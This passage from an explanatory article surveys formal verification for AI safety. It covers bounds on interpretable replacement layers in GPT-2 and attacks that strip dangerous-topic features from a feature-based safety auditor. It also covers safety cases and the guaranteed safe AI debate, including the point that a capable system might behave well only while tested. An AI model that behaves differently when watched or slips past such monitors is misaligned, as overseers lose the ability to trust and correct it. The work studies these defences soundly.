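Every premise in the argument is harder to support for language models. Nobody has a formula that defines "a harmless answer", the possible inputs include any text, and the networks are much larger than those in the verification contests. The workshop report *Science of Safe AI* calls formal bounds an attractive defence but says strong ones are difficult to achieve for language models in practice.

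Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, took on a smaller task. To learn what a language model is computing, researchers often train an interpretable replacement network that imitates one layer of the model with thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature gets a label such as "mold growth". A safety auditor might read the labels of the active features and block a request when they suggest a dangerous topic. This is useful only if the replacement behaves like the real layer and the labels don't change when someone rephrases the request.

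For each word in a sentence, Ladner and Althoff define the convex hull of its synonyms' vectors. Combining these hulls gives an input set that contains every possible synonym replacement. Ideally, a verifier would carry this set through the whole model, but the enclosures often become too loose to be useful. In the experiments, Ladner and Althoff ran paraphrases through the model and recorded the values at each layer. They used the smallest box around those values as the layer's input set, so the values for a paraphrase they didn't run could fall outside it.

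They then used zonotopes in the tool CORA to bound the largest difference between the replacement and the part of the model it imitates. In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the bound for one type of replacement was below 1 at layer 1 but much larger in later layers. Attacks also found larger differences in those later layers, so the increase does not come only from loose bounds. Retraining the layer 6 replacement with zonotopes cut the bound by about 90%, but the median bound was still around 50. The retrained replacement also used fewer features on an ordinary input, an average of 13.9 instead of 74.4.

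The verifier also checked which of the 20 most active features must stay in the top 20. It computed an interval for each of the 24,576 features over the box. A feature is certain to stay if fewer than 20 others have an upper bound at or above its lower bound. Only 2 or 3 of the top 20 passed this test.

That count is a lower limit, and the test is looser than it needs to be because it compares separate intervals, which creates the dependency problem described in the section on intervals. Before the activation function, each feature is an affine function of the same inputs, so a verifier could bound the difference between two features exactly. Comparing the 20 features with all the others this way would take about 380 million multiplications, which is little work for a modern computer. More of the 20 features might then prove stable.

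A replacement that loses a feature isn't necessarily wrong. GPT-2 changes its predicted next word for 21% of the paraphrases that replace a single word, so a faithful replacement should change too. The attacks also search the whole box, where most points correspond to no sentence, as with the boxes around sentence embeddings. For a request about how to "culture a sample", one attack removed all four biological features from the eight most active, but Ladner and Althoff give no sentence that produces the point in the box where this happened.

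They have no proof for a whole model, but they propose to verify one block at a time and check that each block's output set fits inside the next block's input set. Boxes suit this because containment in a box is easy to check, unlike containment in a zonotope. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes are currently about five times too small for the sets to fit. Even a complete chain of proofs would show only that the labels describe the model accurately. The replacement could still lack a feature for the danger an auditor is looking for.

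### What safety cases for advanced AI accept as formal evidence

Lee and colleagues list formal methods as one of seven kinds of evidence, alongside tests, expert judgement and data from operation. They see its main use as supporting claims about design and containment, such as the claim that a system with no connection to outside networks can't send data over them. Proofs of this kind usually concern the software around the model, which engineers can specify much more precisely than the model's answers. Lee and colleagues also accept proofs about parts of a model as support for an explanation of how it works, so a result like Ladner and Althoff's could provide such support.

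They warn that deductive arguments need stable premises and are "rarely sufficient for emergent or probabilistic behaviours". For such behaviours, the templates rely on experiments, comparisons with earlier systems and statistical estimates of risk. But many of the reviewed cases claim that a system is no worse than some baseline without stating whether the baseline is safe, and at most 10% of the studies link their claims to monitoring after deployment.

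### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think formal evidence should have a much larger role. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues propose that an advanced system should come with a proof that it meets a specification of which effects on its surroundings are acceptable. A verifier would produce the proof using a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect those surroundings. The proof would show that the system meets the specification in that model, either with certainty or with a bound on the probability of failure.

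The argument for this approach is that tests can't cover every situation, and a capable system might behave well only while someone is testing it. A proof covers every case in its model, and readers can confirm it with a small checker without having to trust the person or AI that wrote it. AI can also reduce the work of writing proofs. Ladner and Althoff, for instance, used AI tools to help write their proofs in Lean, which then checked them.

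Critics reply that the difficult part is the world model. Andrew Dickson argues in the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about a model of the world, and that the threats people worry about most are too complex to model precisely. Proving that a molecule won't harm people, for example, would require an accurate model of the human body, which better theorem provers don't supply. Participants in the *Science of Safe AI* workshop also raised the concern that planning for an exaggerated worst case could make a system so cautious that it becomes less safe.

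Supporters can answer part of this by proving properties of something smaller than a language model. If the model's job is to write a short program or design a small controller, a verifier can check that output before anyone uses it, without a proof about the model's weights. The controllers in the closed-loop contest are about the right size for this. A world model can also include margins for what it leaves out, just as an uncertainty set covers unknown coefficients in robust optimisation.

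How well this answer works depends on the application. Engineers can write down the physics of a robot arm in a fenced cell and measure how far the real arm departs from it. A system that gives advice to millions of people would need a world model that predicts what those people do next, and engineers have no comparable way to bound that model's error.
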